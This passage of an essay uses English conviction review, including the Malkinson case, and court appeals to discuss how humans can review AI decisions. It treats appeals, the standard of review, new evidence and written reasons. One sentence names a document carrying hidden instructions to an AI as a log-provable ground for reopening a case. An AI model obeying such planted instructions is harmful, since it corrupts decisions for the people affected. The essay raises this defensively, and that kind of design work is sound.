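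The commission's great advantage over a curative petition is its power to investigate, because a prisoner can't order a DNA test or open a police file. By the mid-2020s the commission had received more than 30,000 applications to review convictions or sentences and had referred a little over 800 of them (less than 3%). About 70% of the referred appeals succeeded, so roughly one application in fifty changed the result.

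The 70% success rate is an average, so it is a poor guide to the weakest cases referred. If 60 of every 100 referrals had a 90% chance of success and the other 40 had a 40% chance, 70 would succeed. The rate is therefore weak support for critics who sometimes call the commission too cautious because a "real possibility" ought to include many cases that fail. The cases the commission turns away matter most for judging the test.

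### Andrew Malkinson

One of those was Andrew Malkinson's. In 2004 a jury convicted him of a rape in Greater Manchester on eyewitness testimony, with no DNA evidence against him. In 2007 scientists found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. Malkinson applied to the commission in 2009. It refused him in 2012 without ordering new DNA tests, and again in 2020, the year he left prison after 17 years. The legal charity APPEAL then obtained fresh DNA evidence, and further tests pointed to another man. The commission referred the case to the Court of Appeal in January 2023, and the court quashed the conviction that July.

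Under the test, the commission must predict what the court would do. If the court trusts eyewitnesses too much, accurate predictions will reproduce that error, and the judges will never see the cases that might change their minds. The high success rate of referred cases would then make the commission seem to be choosing well. An AI filter trained to predict which appeals the final reviewer will allow would have the same flaw, because it would hold back appeals against the errors that the reviewer makes with confidence.

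Malkinson's case only partly supports this argument. The court readily quashed the conviction when it saw the new DNA evidence, so the commission may have been more cautious than the court whose decision it was trying to predict. The commission also made its prediction before gathering the evidence that would have changed the answer, and better investigation would have helped Malkinson under any test. Chris Henley, the barrister who reviewed the commission's handling of the case in 2024, concluded that the commission could have brought about his exoneration almost ten years earlier.

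There is a reasonable case for keeping the prediction. The court has to hear every referral, so a commission that ignored the court's standards would fill the court's lists with appeals that were bound to fail, raise prisoners' hopes, and reopen the case for victims. Changing the commission's test also would not by itself change how the judges decide.

Scotland's commission asks whether a miscarriage of justice may have occurred and whether a referral is in the interests of justice, without predicting the outcome of an appeal. In February 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed removing the prediction from the English test too. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has begun to go back through thousands of its old refusals to find cases that newer DNA techniques might resolve.

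An automated system could keep a predictive filter and check it by sending a random sample of rejected cases to independent review. This would be cruel to prisoners if it raised false hopes, but a company could review rejected insurance claims or product listings without telling anyone until it found an error.

### Bringing in human experts only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose court appeals as a model for AI in *How AI can learn from the law*. They argue that organisations often involve people at the wrong stage, usually by having a person confirm every AI decision. They would let the AI decide alone and bring in a human expert only when someone affected by a decision objects.

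Their first reason is cost, since experts are scarce and most people won't appeal. They also cite evidence that people are less reliable than algorithms at many routine judgments, so having a person check every decision can make the results worse. But an appeal brings in someone who knows things about the case that the AI was never given. It gives that person a voice, allows for moral judgment, and may reveal a factor the designers should add to the system.

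This might work in the medical examples. A program that ranks patients for kidney transplants may sensibly consider their distance from the donor, but that rule could be unfair to a patient in Hawaii, who is far from most donors. A human reviewer could make an exception. In fertility treatment, an AI can judge from microscope images which embryo to implant. A young patient may accept its choice because she can try again, but an older patient who may have no more eggs might want an embryologist to look.

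One difficulty in the kidney example is that moving one patient up the list moves another down, and the second patient, unlike the opposing party in a lawsuit, takes no part in the appeal. A donated kidney also lasts only a day or two outside the body, so patients would have to appeal their place on the list well before any particular organ became available.

Cohen and colleagues borrow three features from American courts. One is the *standard of review*, which is how much the second decision-maker defers to the first. Appeal judges reconsider questions of law from scratch but overturn findings of fact only for clear error, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Similarly, a human might defer to an AI on whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, but decide afresh whether the system is fair. Another feature is specialisation, with one expert team hearing all the appeals about a given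 system, as a single American court hears patent appeals. The last is control over access to appeals. Fees and penalties discourage weak appeals, much as in Shavell's model, and free "appeal assistants" could help patients who would otherwise give up.

A specialist team could also see patterns that aren't visible in any single case. The article's example is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. Black patients' care had cost less at the same level of illness, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. The article suggests that the bias would be obvious to a team that saw enough appeals together.

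That seems optimistic. A patient who was never offered extra help would usually not know that an algorithm had considered it, and so might never appeal. Even people who know about a decision rarely contest it, as the low appeal rate in Medicare Advantage shows, and a patient whom the AI wrongly declares healthy has no reason to. Human review only on appeal therefore works much better for visible refusals than for errors patients don't notice, which also need an audit.

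The evidence for the proposal is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They found almost no direct comparisons between ways of involving people, and offered their article partly to encourage such research. In a later study, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), volunteers judged legal cases from witness testimony with the help of an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who gave their verdict before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who saw it first. Seeing it first brought no statistically significant benefit when the AI was right, in the larger of the two experiments. A human who hears appeals normally sees the AI's verdict first, which is the worse order.

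### Which features of courts carry over

An organisation can easily fix that problem by giving the appeal reviewer the file without the AI's verdict, recording the reviewer's answer, and only then comparing it with the AI's. Courts can't do this, because an appeal is an argument about the first judgment.

An AI review system can in principle also have a *different panel* rehear a case, but changing the reviewer in name only is not enough. The judges who reheard Pinochet's case had not already committed themselves to an answer. The same model, run again without a record of its first answer, still tends to repeat it, and even a model from another company may share the error. A human reviewer is more promising, provided they do not work under the manager who wants the verdict to stand. Cohen and colleagues would allow appeals to go to the team that built or deployed the AI, which has the expertise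 but also a reason to defend its product.

*New evidence* is the ground for reopening that best carries over to automated decisions. It cleared Malkinson, and Jackson's objection does not apply to it because the second decision-maker knows something the first did not. The English commission shows that the right to submit evidence is little use to someone who cannot find any. An appeal body for automated decisions would therefore need a budget for tests and the power to obtain records from the organisation that made the decisions.

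The arbitrators' long *written reasons* allowed the Delhi Metro judges to identify the exact step the arbitrators had skipped. An AI can write equally long reasons, but they may not describe how it reached its verdict. A reviewer can still check them against the file for a missing step or a false statement of fact. However, a mention of something in the reasons is much weaker evidence that the system considered it.

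*Narrow grounds* would also work well for AI review. The equivalents of an undisclosed link or a missing notice would be a verdict based on another customer's file, an outdated version of the rules, or a document with hidden instructions to the AI. Logs can prove all of these without a dispute over the merits, and a system could reopen every affected case automatically, without waiting for a tip such as an anonymous telephone call.

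Courts keep the grounds for reopening a judgment narrow partly because judges are few and hearings are expensive. That reason applies less strongly to an AI, which can reread a file for a few cents. People still need to rely on settled decisions, so the organisation might reread old cases freely but require strong evidence before changing a result that somebody has acted on.

When a high court corrects an error of law, lower courts must follow the correction in later cases, but an AI reviewer, like the filters on social media, may repeat a mistake after somebody has overruled it.
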